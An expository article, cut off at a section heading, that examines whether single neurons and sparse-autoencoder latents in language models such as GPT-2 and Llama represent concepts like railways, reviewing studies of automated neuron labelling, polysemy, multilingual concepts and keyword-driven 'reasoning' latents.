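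The gain is less clear on another measure. The probability GPT-2 gave to the right answer in the other categories fell by 22 points with the selective method and by 16 with the blunt one. Both methods alter half a layer at once, so the experiment cannot show that the middle range of any single neuron carries a concept, but it does give some reason to think that one label for a neuron's whole range is too crude.

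Choi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their collection of neuron descriptions for Llama. They based the descriptions on the strongest passages because earlier work had often found these useful, but they sometimes saw model behaviour that depended on weaker activations.

### How GPT-4 labels a neuron and marks the label

OpenAI used GPT-4 to score its labels as well as to write them. The process has three steps, called explaining, simulating and correlating.

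To explain a neuron, GPT-4 receives some of the neuron's strongest passages as a list of tokens, with the neuron's activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It answers with a short phrase, such as "railways".

To simulate the neuron, a model receives the phrase and a passage, but not the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The prediction is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to 10 and 40% to 8, the simulated activation is 9.2.

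Correlating means comparing the simulated activations with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step, and a correlation near 0 means that the label is useless for predicting them. Here is an invented example with one short sentence and two competing labels:

| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "railways" | Simulated from "leaving a place" |
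|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| train | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| station | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with the real values** | | **0.99** | **−0.21** |

The label "railways" easily scores highest, but "transport" or "words found in railway text" would probably have produced the same simulation. The score can distinguish two labels only if they lead to different predictions on the passages used for scoring.

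OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels in its collection scored poorly, and that GPT-4's labels were still worse than people's. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, have a label that scores 0.8 or more. OpenAI says a score that high means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which doesn't include its weaker activations.

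### Testing the best labels on new sentences

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these high-scoring labels on sentences that could expose their mistakes. They drew 300 of the 1,700 at random and built two sets of sentences for each. For the first set, they asked GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. If the label is right, the neuron should fire on all of them. For the second set, they searched a large corpus for strings that make the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether each string fits the label. They then checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

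The first set mainly tests a label's precision, which is the share of strings fitting the label on which the neuron fires. The second mainly tests its recall, which is the share of strings on which the neuron fires that fit the label. Average precision was 0.64, so on average the neurons failed to fire on over a third of the strings that fitted their labels. Average recall was 0.50, so on average half of the strings on which the neurons fired didn't fit their labels. Labels chosen at random would have done far worse, so these labels do carry information, but they were the best 0.6% of the collection.

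Part of this may come from a strict definition of firing. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero, so a neuron that gives 9 on "train" and 0.1 on "bakery" counts as firing on both. A higher threshold might exclude many of the activations on words like "bakery" and raise recall, but it would also exclude some on words like "train" and lower precision, so it probably wouldn't improve both.

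A label's original score did not predict how well it would do on these tests. The score's correlation with a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but a researcher still can't simply trust a label that scores 0.9 more than one that scores 0.8.

Huang and colleagues found that a neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and that the days it missed had no "on" before them. The neuron seems to have responded partly to a position in a phrase that days of the week often fill. A neuron that fires on "by train", "by tram" and "by bus" could look like a transport neuron for the same reason, and a good test would be whether it also fires on "by email".

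Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", fired about as strongly on "major", "significant" and "enormous" as on "minor", "trivial" and "tiny". Among 100 labels with broadly similar errors, at least six involved opposites. In most of the other cases, the neuron fired on a coherent group of strings unrelated to the label, as one would expect of a polysemantic neuron.

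Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for other labels. If the same holds for railway neurons, "words that begin with 'rail'" would be a safer label than "rail transport" for predicting where the neuron fires.

### Why the score misses the trams

A label can have errors like these and still score highly, because it is scored on very few passages. According to Huang and colleagues, each score is based on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Their example is a neuron that fires on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the error affects the score only if one of the ten passages contains "2001".

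Suppose instead that a neuron has the label "railways and tramways" but ignores trams completely. The five strongest passages are unlikely to expose the error. They are on the list because the neuron fired strongly on something else, so a tram will appear in them only by accident, for example in a passage about trains that also mentions a tram. That leaves the random passages. If a share p of the corpus mentions trams, the probability that at least one of five random passages does so is:

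1 − (1 − p)⁵

If 0.1% of passages mention trams (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of five random passages mentions them is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. If a thousand neurons had this wrong label, a tram passage would turn up for about five of them. Even then, it would be only one passage out of ten, and the score might drop only a little.

Taking more random passages is an inefficient remedy. The scorer would need about 3,000 passages for each neuron to have a 95% chance of including one about a tram, but writing a sentence about a tram takes a few seconds. Huang and colleagues used the label to decide which sentences to try, so their tests found errors that the scores had missed.

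Random passages are better at catching labels that are far too broad. If a label were "nouns", the simulator would predict firing on nearly every passage, and five random ones would be enough to show that the label was wrong. If the label is "transport" but the neuron responds only to rail, random passages are less likely to reveal the error. Most of them aren't about transport, so the simulator would correctly predict no firing with either label. If 3% of passages concerned other kinds of transport (another invented figure), five random passages would include at least one of them only about 14% of the time. The scoring method is therefore weakest at distinguishing between the rail and transport readings.

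### "Transport, specifically railways"

Some labels are hard to test because it's unclear what they predict. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". This might mean that the neuron fires on all sentence-ending punctuation, and most strongly on periods, or that it fires only on periods. If the neuron fired on a question mark, that would count against the label only under the second interpretation.

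"Transport, specifically railways" has the same form, as does Neuronpedia's label for latent 5956, "transportation infrastructure, specifically railways and telecommunications". Someone defending such a label can point to "specifically railways" if the neuron doesn't fire on "bus", and to "transport" if it does. The label looks safe partly because it is compatible with both results.

We could ask a person who wrote such a label which meaning they intended, as Huang and colleagues point out, but the automatic methods don't allow this. The practical solution is to split the label into "railways" and "all transport, but railways most strongly" before testing it. The first predicts no response to text about buses and the second predicts a weaker response than to railways, so testing the neuron on text about buses can show either to be wrong.

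The phrase "related to" causes a similar problem, and more than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contain it. One of Huang and colleagues' examples is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover other Italian dishes, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. "Terms related to railways", one of the labels on latent 5314, could cover trains and locomotives, but also tickets, platforms, commuters and gauges. The label doesn't show whether the latent fires mainly on the first two, which would support the rail reading, or on the others, which would fit the neighbour reading.

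Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language. A short program could state exactly which railway words a neuron responds to. A program that recognises "caught the 8.15 to Leeds" as a train journey would be much harder to write, so researchers who switched to programs might favour explanations about word forms simply because they are easier to write.

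### Do labels identify the neurons that matter?

In the second half of their study, Huang and colleagues tested whether labels can help to find neurons that the model uses. If GPT-2 XL uses its "number" neurons to work with numbers, changing those neurons should change its answers. They chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, and two tasks for each. They used only inputs that the model already answered correctly.

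Huang and colleagues explain the method with an example about years. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. An interchange intervention then replaces the values of certain neurons with the values they have when the input is "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. They built 256 pairs of inputs for each task and counted how often the answer changed as it should.

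They ranked the neurons in a layer by how strongly GPT-4's labels connected them with the concept, then swapped the top 1%, the top 6%, and so on up to the whole layer. For comparison, they swapped the same number of random neurons. They also ranked the neurons without labels, by measuring which ones fired on the relevant tokens and not on others.

On most tasks, the neurons picked by label had no more effect than the random ones. Numbers were the only exception, and even there, picking neurons by label worked much worse than ranking them by measured activations.

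Measured activations picked out more effective neurons than the labels did. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by activation accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. The labels' failure therefore can't be explained by supposing that no small group of neurons matters much to these tasks, in which case no method of choosing them would have worked. Activations contained useful information about which neurons to change, and the labels had lost most of it.

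The result still offers little support for the idea of a single railway neuron. The top 20% of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping one neuron changed the answer as predicted. However, none of their tasks concerned transport, and they studied only GPT-2 XL, so a single neuron could matter more on other tasks or in other models.

Their tests of firing gave a similar result. They trained a simple classifier to recognise a label's concept from the activations of several neurons with similar labels. Its combined score for precision and recall rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen. But sixteen random neurons reached 0.69, so the improvement is weak evidence for labelling groups instead of single neurons. Information about a concept is spread so widely through a layer that almost any handful of neurons contains some of it. A group's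 ability to detect railway text therefore would not show that its neurons have any special connection with railways.

### What later methods have improved

Labels have become better and much cheaper since 2023, but the strongest passages still strongly influence them. Choi and colleagues improved the explaining step by generating many candidate labels for each neuron and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. Their published collection used 25 candidates for each direction of each neuron.

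In one of their examples, a candidate label for a neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was about mentions of stability, reliability or quality, and it scored 0.08. Another candidate listed word fragments, including "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scored 0.86. The neuron responds to a piece of spelling that "stable" happens to contain. Without the second candidate, the best available label would have scored no more than 0.28. A railway neuron that fires on the letters "tram" in "trampling" would be the same kind of case, and this method would have a reasonable chance of labelling it correctly if "trampling" appeared among the strongest passages.

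The machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and descriptions by people scored 0.55. In 2023, GPT-4 still did worse than people. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because the method selects descriptions that do well on this kind of score. People's modest score suggests that many neurons don't have a good short description.

Choi and colleagues still score each label on only 25 passages, the 20 strongest from a held-out part of the corpus and five random ones. The 2023 method also used five random passages, so the calculation about trams again gives about 0.5%.

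The cost of labelling has fallen more than the error rate. Choi and colleagues estimate that their labels cost about 4.6 cents per neuron. The research group EleutherAI estimates that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At the lower price, less than a tenth of a cent per label, it is practical to label every latent in a dictionary, but people will then use far more labels than they could check by hand.

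Two ideas from 2023 deal more directly with the missing trams. OpenAI found that it could raise scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its own label, running them through the model, and revising the label based on the activations. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark for methods of describing what a function or neuron does, uses automated agents that choose all their own inputs. An agent testing whether a function responds to countries can try "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", then use the results to choose what to try next.

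For the neuron that ignores trams, either approach could find the error with one well-chosen sentence. An agent could then try "ferry" to see how far the neuron's scope extends, and "handrail" to see whether it responds to the letters "rail" alone. But an agent that tried only "train", "railway" and "locomotive", and got a high activation each time, would produce the same label as the list of strongest passages, with more confidence.

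## Does a neuron respond to a word or to its meaning?

One test uses a word with more than one meaning, such as "train", which can be a vehicle or what runners do before a race. A neuron that detects the word should fire on both uses, while one that stands for rail transport should fire only when the word means the vehicle. A second test uses two words with the same meaning, such as "tram" and "streetcar", the American word for a tram. A neuron that stands for rail transport should fire on both, while one that detects the string "tram" should not fire on "streetcar".

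Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ran both kinds of test on whole layers of neurons. They suspected that researchers misread many neurons that fire on both meanings of "bank". Such a neuron looks polysemantic but may simply respond to the word itself.

### Four kinds of sentence pair

Their method compares sentences in pairs. The examples here are invented:

| Word | Meaning | Example pair |
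|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "We missed the train" / "She slept on the train" |
| Same | Different | "We missed the train" / "The runners train at dawn" |
| Different | Same | "We missed the tram" / "We missed the streetcar" |
| Different | Different | "We missed the tram" / "He salted the soup" |

Their own pairs were harder than the "train" example because they treated nouns and verbs as separate words. A railway train and the train of a wedding dress would be closer to the pairs they used. They took 407 words with two clearly different meanings from SemCor, a collection of mostly 1960s text in which people have marked the meaning of each word. Each meaning appeared in at least five sentences.

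For each sentence, they recorded every neuron's activation in each MLP layer at the word in question. They then measured how similar the two sentences' activations were, mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are in the same proportions and near 0 when they are unrelated.

In all nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion, sharing a word made the activations more alike than sharing a meaning did. Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of this difference as a lexical contribution ratio:

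R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

Each term is an average similarity. R is 0 if word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 if the word accounts for all the extra similarity. For Llama 2 70B, the average over all layers is 0.117 for pairs that share only a word and 0.076 for pairs that share only a meaning, a difference of 0.041. The reported R is 0.45, so the denominator must be about 0.09.

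If the contributions of a shared word and a shared meaning simply add up, a ratio of 0.45 means that the word accounts for nearly three quarters of the total similarity they add, not 45%, and the meaning accounts for the rest. When a shared word adds w and a shared meaning adds m, the ratio is (w − m) / (w + m). For Llama 2 70B, w is about 0.066 and m is about 0.025. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from additivity was below 0.04 in every model, but 0.04 would not be small next to a total of 0.09.

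Meaning counts for more in later layers. In GPT-2, the ratio falls unevenly from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. By the same arithmetic, the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%. In Llama 2 13B, the ratio falls from 0.91 to 0.26. A neuron that fires on "train" is therefore more likely to be a word detector if it is in an early layer than in a late one. The latents for "rail" at the start of GPT-2 also suggest this.

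The ratio stayed above zero in every layer of every model, and the result doesn't depend on old text. In a repeat of the experiment with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, GPT-2's ratio was even higher, though it still fell from 0.98 to 0.57.

The comparison favours the word, though, because synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning, whereas two uses of "train" are exactly the same word. "Tram" and "streetcar" come from British and American texts about different cities, and a good model should predict different continuations after them. Ait Hou and Hwa also found usable synonyms for only 251 of their 407 words. They report the same pattern across layers with a version of the ratio that doesn't use synonyms, so poor synonyms are unlikely to explain the whole result.

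### How many neurons separate the meanings?

Similarity across a whole layer reveals little about any one neuron, so Ait Hou and Hwa also scored neurons individually. They took the difference between a neuron's average activation on a word's two meanings and divided it by the standard deviation. A hypothetical neuron that averages 9 on the vehicle and 3 on the verb, with a standard deviation of 2, would score 3. The researchers called neurons sense-selective if they scored above 2, and sense-blind if they scored below 0.5 and had above-median activation.

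Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in any layer of the four smallest models. In GPT-2, this is about 25 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The highest reported share was 1.8%, in the first layer of Pythia-1B. Some of these neurons may have scored above 2 by chance. If activations followed a bell curve, over 1% of neurons would do so with only five sentences per meaning. The average word had about ten sentences per meaning, which makes such chance results much rarer.

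For each word, they then looked for the 50 neurons in GPT-2 that fired most consistently and specifically on it, without using its meanings. About 67% of these neurons were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. This result seems the most relevant to a neuron that someone found because it fires on "train". However, the search favored neurons that fire about equally on all of a word's sentences. A neuron that fired on "train" in sentences about railways but not in sentences about runners would look inconsistent and rank low, so the method tends to exclude neurons that respond to meaning.

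Sparse autoencoders only partly solve the problem. Depending on the model and layer, between 18% and 36% of the latents active on an ambiguous word were sense-blind, meaning they responded similarly to both meanings. At the start of GPT-2, an ambiguous word activated about 34 latents on average, and about 10 of them were sense-blind. A dictionary with four times as many latents gave almost the same shares. These shares cover only latents active on ambiguous words, so they don't imply that a third of a whole dictionary is sense-blind.

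A latent that responds similarly to a word's different meanings isn't necessarily a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa pick out latent 5132, from the same GPT-2 dictionary as the latent for railways and telecommunications. Its label on Neuronpedia is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it fires on 47.5% of their inputs and responds similarly to both meanings of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell". They conclude that it encodes word form, but these words have different forms, so the latent more likely responds to something very general, such as a grammatical role. To show that a unit detects the word "train", one would also have to show that it doesn't fire on most other words.

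### Removing the neurons that separate the meanings

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether the sense-selective neurons affect GPT-2's predictions by setting groups of 142 neurons to their average values at the ambiguous word. They did this for 53 words and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability.

| Neurons ablated | Change on texts with meaning A | Change on texts with meaning B |
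|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons for meaning B made texts with that meaning much harder to predict and hardly affected other texts. The result for meaning A is weaker, because removing random neurons changed the perplexity of the same texts by slightly more, in the opposite direction. On average, removing sense-selective neurons produced a gap between the two meanings 6.6 times as large as removing sense-blind neurons did.

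A second measure gave a similar result. GPT-2 favoured words that fitted the right meaning 73% of the time. Removing the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. In the smaller models, removing sense-selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing the comparison groups, but in models with 12 or 13 billion parameters it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

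So GPT-2 seems to have a small number of neurons that respond to the meaning of an ambiguous word and influence the model's predictions. But the ablations removed 142 neurons at a time, so they don't show that any single neuron represents the meaning by itself.

### What should we expect of a railway neuron?

If all we know about a neuron is that it fires strongly on "train", these results make it reasonable to expect that it also fires on the verb. They can't settle the question for any particular neuron, because one neuron in a GPT-2 layer could follow the meaning perfectly and barely change the average similarity across all 3,072.

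It also matters that Ait Hou and Hwa read the activations at the ambiguous word itself. In "The train was late" and "The train of her dress was torn", GPT-2 has processed only "The train" at that point, so every neuron must have the same activation in both sentences. A neuron could still distinguish the meanings a few words later, but their measurements would miss it.

BERT and ELECTRA allow a partial check, because they use the words on both sides of a given word. Their lowest ratios are 0.21 and 0.25, compared with 0.29 for GPT-2, so missing context may explain some of the effect, but probably not most of it. ELECTRA's ratio also rises back to 0.54 in its last layer, even though it has the whole sentence.

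A test of one neuron can avoid this difficulty by putting the context first. "At the station we boarded the train" and "At the gym we watched the boxers train" both make the meaning clear before the last word. If the neuron fired equally on "train" in many pairs like this, the results would strongly favor the word-form reading over the rail reading. If it fired only on the first, this would count against the word-form reading, but the neuron might still be responding to "station" and "boarded" rather than to the train. Tests with inserted keywords can help distinguish these two possibilities.

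"Tram" has hardly any other common meaning, so the main test becomes whether the neuron also responds to "streetcar". A negative result is harder to interpret, because the neuron could be detecting the string "tram" or responding to trams in European settings.

### Does context change the response?

Other experiments have found representations that follow a word's meaning. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) recorded only whether each number in a model's vector for a token was positive or negative. To find a pattern for vehicles, they ran vehicle words through the model one at a time and picked the positions whose signs best distinguished these words from the rest of the vocabulary. A word's vehicle score in a sentence is the share of those positions that have the expected sign.

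They then took ambiguous words and compared each word's score in a sentence that matched the concept with its score in one that didn't. In Qwen 3.5-4B, "train" scored 0.931 as a vehicle and 0.448 in its other meaning. Across four models, the score was higher in the matching sentence in 69% to 83% of cases. The lowest result was 48 of 70 cases. If each case were a coin toss, a result of at least 48 would happen about once in 700 attempts.

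However, "train" is far from typical, as the average difference between the two scores was only 0.015 to 0.044. For a concept with 40 positions (an invented but realistic number), changing one sign moves the score by 0.025, so the average difference amounts to one or two signs. Some words scored higher in their other meaning, such as "copper", which scored 0.923 there and 0.780 as a metal.

These findings are compatible with those of Ait Hou and Hwa. A word could produce mostly the same pattern wherever it appears, while the context shifts the pattern slightly towards the right meaning. Nalagatla and colleagues count how many shifts are in the right direction, and many are, while the average similarities reflect the size of the shift. For "train", the shift seems to be large in at least one model, which is some reason to think that a neuron could distinguish the vehicle from the verb.

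The patterns involve many positions in the vector rather than a single neuron. Nalagatla and colleagues also applied the same procedure to individual MLP neurons, using words without a surrounding sentence. The sign of the best neuron for a concept scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on average, where 0.5 means no relation to the concept. A score of 0.82 could mean that the neuron has the expected sign on 82% of vehicle words and also on 18% of all other tokens, which would be tens of thousands of tokens in these models. That is much too broad for the label "vehicles", though a neuron might match the concept more closely if the measure included how strongly it fires.

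### Do latents follow the meaning better?

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences to test whether latents respond to a word or to its meaning. The sentences in each pair shared a word, which had the same meaning in both sentences for half of the pairs. They gave the model each sentence followed by a short phrase repeating the word, such as "The space means", and checked which latent fired most strongly at the repeated word. By that point, even a model that reads from left to right has seen the whole sentence.

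If latents followed meanings, the strongest latent should stay the same when the meaning does and change when the meaning changes. For an existing sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, the strongest latent was the same in 94% of pairs with the same meaning, but also in 62% of pairs with different meanings. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 74% and 70%, so knowing whether the meaning changed would hardly help predict whether the strongest latent did. Using the strongest latent to judge whether two meanings matched was 66% accurate for GPT-2 small and 52% for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 50% for guessing.

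The strongest latent can also differ between two uses of a word without following the word's meaning. In one pair, "ball" was a dance in one sentence and a billiard ball in the other. The strongest latent for the dance sentence promoted "oons", "istics" and "park", among other tokens. These three tokens complete the words "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", though Minegishi and colleagues take "park" as a sign of a social gathering. The latent looks similar to latent 5314, which fires on "rail" and promotes "roads" and "ways". The results for "space" are stronger evidence that the latent follows meaning. The strongest latent for outer space promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", while the one for a gap between teeth promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated".

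Minegishi and colleagues also report that, for pairs with different meanings, the strongest latent differed more often in deeper layers, and more often in the output of attention than in that of the MLP. This would make sense, because attention brings in the context. But they point out that a latent chosen at random would nearly always differ between two sentences, whatever the sentences meant. The attention latents did worse on a score that also reflects how often the strongest latent stayed the same when the meaning did, so some of the apparent improvement may just be instability.

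The test is strict because it considers only the strongest latent. A latent for the string "train" could always fire most strongly while weaker latents distinguished the vehicle from the verb. The results are therefore a reason for caution about the latent a researcher is most likely to notice, but they don't rule out a weaker latent that tracks meaning better.

### Can the same unit respond in several languages?

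Translations separate form and meaning more sharply than English synonyms do. The Spanish "ferrocarril" and the German "Eisenbahn" both mean "railway", but neither contains "rail" or "train", and they don't resemble each other. A neuron that detects English railway words should not fire on either. The same is true of one that detects typical English neighbours such as "platform" and "gauge", because the neighbouring words in Spanish or German text are different too. A neuron that stands for rail, or for transport in general, should fire on both.

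"Tram" would be a poor test word, since several languages use the same string. Years, clock times and the names of train manufacturers near the test word can also appear unchanged in any language, so a neuron that responds to them might fire in German text as well. Including a word such as "Eisenhower" would help show whether the neuron responds only to the letters "Eisen" at the start of "Eisenbahn".

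There is good evidence that models represent some concepts in a form shared by several languages. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B lists of translated words and asked it for the next translation. In one run the model had to translate "book" from German into Italian, and in another, "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the whole vector for the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and checked the model's output.

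When the vector was copied at an early layer, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". When it was copied between about layers 12 and 16, the model produced the Italian for "lemon", which was not the right answer to either prompt. At later layers, the model produced the Italian for "book". The vector at the middle layers therefore carried the choice of language but not yet the concept, so an experimenter could change the language without changing the concept.

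This leaves two possibilities. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language, or it might have a German version and convert it directly into an Italian one. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same concept in several languages and inserted the average at the word that the model was translating. If each language had its own version, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. But it translated better than before. The researchers report similar results for six other models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 2B.

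One reason averaging might help is that a word and its translation often have different additional meanings. The usual German word for a train, "Zug", can also mean a draught or a move in chess, while the English word "train" can also be a verb. Averaging their vectors would strengthen the meaning they share and weaken the others. If this explanation is right, the vectors for individual words contain other meanings as well as the shared concept, which again fits the idea that much of the pattern depends on the word itself.

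These experiments concern whole vectors of thousands of numbers, so they show that a model could have a railway concept common to several languages, but not that any one neuron stands for it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, looked for individual neurons that matter in several languages and found that such neurons make up a growing share of language-related neurons in newer models. But they counted a neuron only if removing it noticeably changed the model's output on every sentence they tried in all six languages. A neuron devoted to railways would fail this test, because most sentences aren't about railways.

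Even if a railway neuron fired on "ferrocarril" and "Eisenbahn", it might not be responding to their meaning. Training text probably contains dictionaries, language lessons, translated documents and bilingual signs, in which "Eisenbahn" appears next to "railway". A neuron could learn from these to associate the two words, just as it could learn to associate "tram" with "stop". It might then respond to a longer list of strings in several languages without representing what they have in common.

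Translation pairs weaken the test more for common words than for rare ones. "Railway" and "Eisenbahn" must often appear together, but the neuron would have much less opportunity to learn the pairing for an obscure mountain railway word in a language with few translated texts. Researchers with access to the training text could count how often the words in each pair occur together and check whether the neuron still fires on the rarest pairs. A model trained on several languages without any translated text would be an even cleaner test, but removing every dictionary entry and bilingual page would be difficult.

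Combining the two kinds of test would also help. The German word "Zug" can mean a train or a chess move. Suppose a neuron fires on it after a mention of a station but not after a mention of a chess game. A neuron that only matched a list of translated strings would respond the same way in both cases. If the neuron also distinguished "train" the vehicle from "train" the verb in English, neither the spelling of "train" nor its pairing with "Zug" could explain its behaviour, though the words "station" and "chess" still might.

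## What do inserted keywords and keyword-free paraphrases show?

If a neuron fires on "train" after "station" but not after "gym", it may distinguish the vehicle from the verb, or it may respond only to "station". Researchers can test which by adding a concept's usual words to text about something else, and by expressing the concept without those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran both tests on latents that appeared to stand for reasoning. None of the latents that went through both passed.

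### Latents that seemed to stand for reasoning

Ma and colleagues found their candidates the same way several earlier studies had, by comparing text that works through a problem with text that doesn't. They sampled 1,000 passages each from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems, step-by-step answers to general questions, and the Pile, and cut every passage to 64 tokens.

For each latent, they took the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d, which is the average on reasoning text minus the average on ordinary text, measured in standard deviations. They kept the 100 latents with the highest d for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, each group's average d was between 0.68 and 1.04.

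Worked solutions are full of phrases like "wait" and "First, I need to", so a latent that only detects one of these phrases would score well when worked solutions are compared with other text. Cutting the passages to 64 tokens may make this worse, because it leaves mostly the opening of a solution, where stock phrases are common. A researcher who looked for transport latents by comparing railway histories with other text would face the same difficulty.

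To test for such latents, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated each candidate most strongly. They then inserted a few of them, usually three tokens, into 500 passages of ordinary text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the tokens at the start, spreading them through the passage, or replacing random words with them. For each latent, they kept the method that raised its activation most compared with ordinary passages with nothing inserted.

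In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded to the insertions. Eight further configurations, with other models or other ways of ranking the latents, widen the range to 43% to 96%. These figures include small rises, down to a d of 0.2, or a fifth of a standard deviation. In the main configurations, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large rise, meaning a d of 0.8 or more. In two older Gemma models, at most 8% showed a large rise.

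Ma and colleagues also don't describe a control with random words. With 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even as the best of eight attempts, but any three stray words might affect a latent by breaking up the text. In the one configuration for which they compare the methods, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the latents. I would want to know how much of that effect three unrelated words would have produced.

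### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some latents hardly responded to inserted tokens, and these might have stood for reasoning itself. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro information about each one, including passages that activated it strongly, and asked what pattern the latent detected. Gemini then wrote passages that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning.

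A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the latent more than half as strongly as the strongest reasoning passage did. A paraphrase counted if it activated the latent less than 5% as strongly as that reasoning passage did. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop after three successes of each kind.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B fired on the "I" in "First, I need to" at the start of a sum about a girl's marbles. It fired about as strongly on "First, I need to wipe the table". It did not fire on "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally", although that paraphrase does the same sum. The latent seems to detect an opening phrase, even though the label "arithmetic reasoning" would have fitted the original passages well.

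Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents this way in the main configurations and 126 in the others. Based on all the evidence collected, Gemini's final classification was that none of them represented reasoning.

We can't tell from this how often the latents fail. Gemini was searching for counterexamples, so a latent that responded correctly to most paraphrases could still be rejected because of a few. Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One passage that supposedly contains no reasoning begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", and goes on to work out which tyre looks low. One paraphrase replaces a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI with a plain statement of where the risks are greatest. A latent that stands for reasoning could still fire on the tyre passage and not on that statement. The marbles example doesn't have this problem.

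The steering experiment is less informative. Ma and colleagues took the three top-ranked latents from one layer of Gemma 3 12B and strongly increased each one while the model answered test questions:

| Latent | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

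Ma and colleagues call the changes "minimal" in their abstract, but steering with latent 1053 lowered the science score by 24 percentage points. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the steering may have damaged the model's ability to give any usable answer. The added activation was twice the highest value seen in reasoning text, and adding that much could harm performance whatever the latent stands for. Ma and colleagues don't regard steering as a reliable way to tell whether a latent encodes reasoning.

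### Why a sparse autoencoder might favour keywords

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect latents that detect keywords. They write the model's vector for a piece of reasoning as

h = a · v + b · g

Here v is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, such as "wait". The other part, g, is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and it is spread evenly over many directions. The autoencoder describes h with one number for each direction, with a penalty of λ per unit of size. The best solution moves each number towards zero by λ/2 and sets any number smaller than λ/2 in size to exactly zero.

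The cue survives this well because all its strength is in one number, while the rest is spread over many small numbers, most of which become zero. As an invented example, suppose that a and b are both 1, g is spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue's number falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy (the square of its size). The numbers for g are typically around 0.1, well below the cut of 0.2, and together keep only about 1% of their energy.

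This argument holds only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own apart from the cue. If all text about railways shared a direction, whatever words it used, the autoencoder could keep that direction as easily as it keeps a keyword. The translation experiments with Llama 2 give some reason to think that concrete nouns do have such a shared component. The argument also applies only to latents, since ordinary training doesn't put this penalty on a model's own neurons. It therefore gives good reason to suspect that a railway latent detects keywords, but much weaker reason to suspect that a railway neuron does.

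### Why "railway" is not like "therefore"

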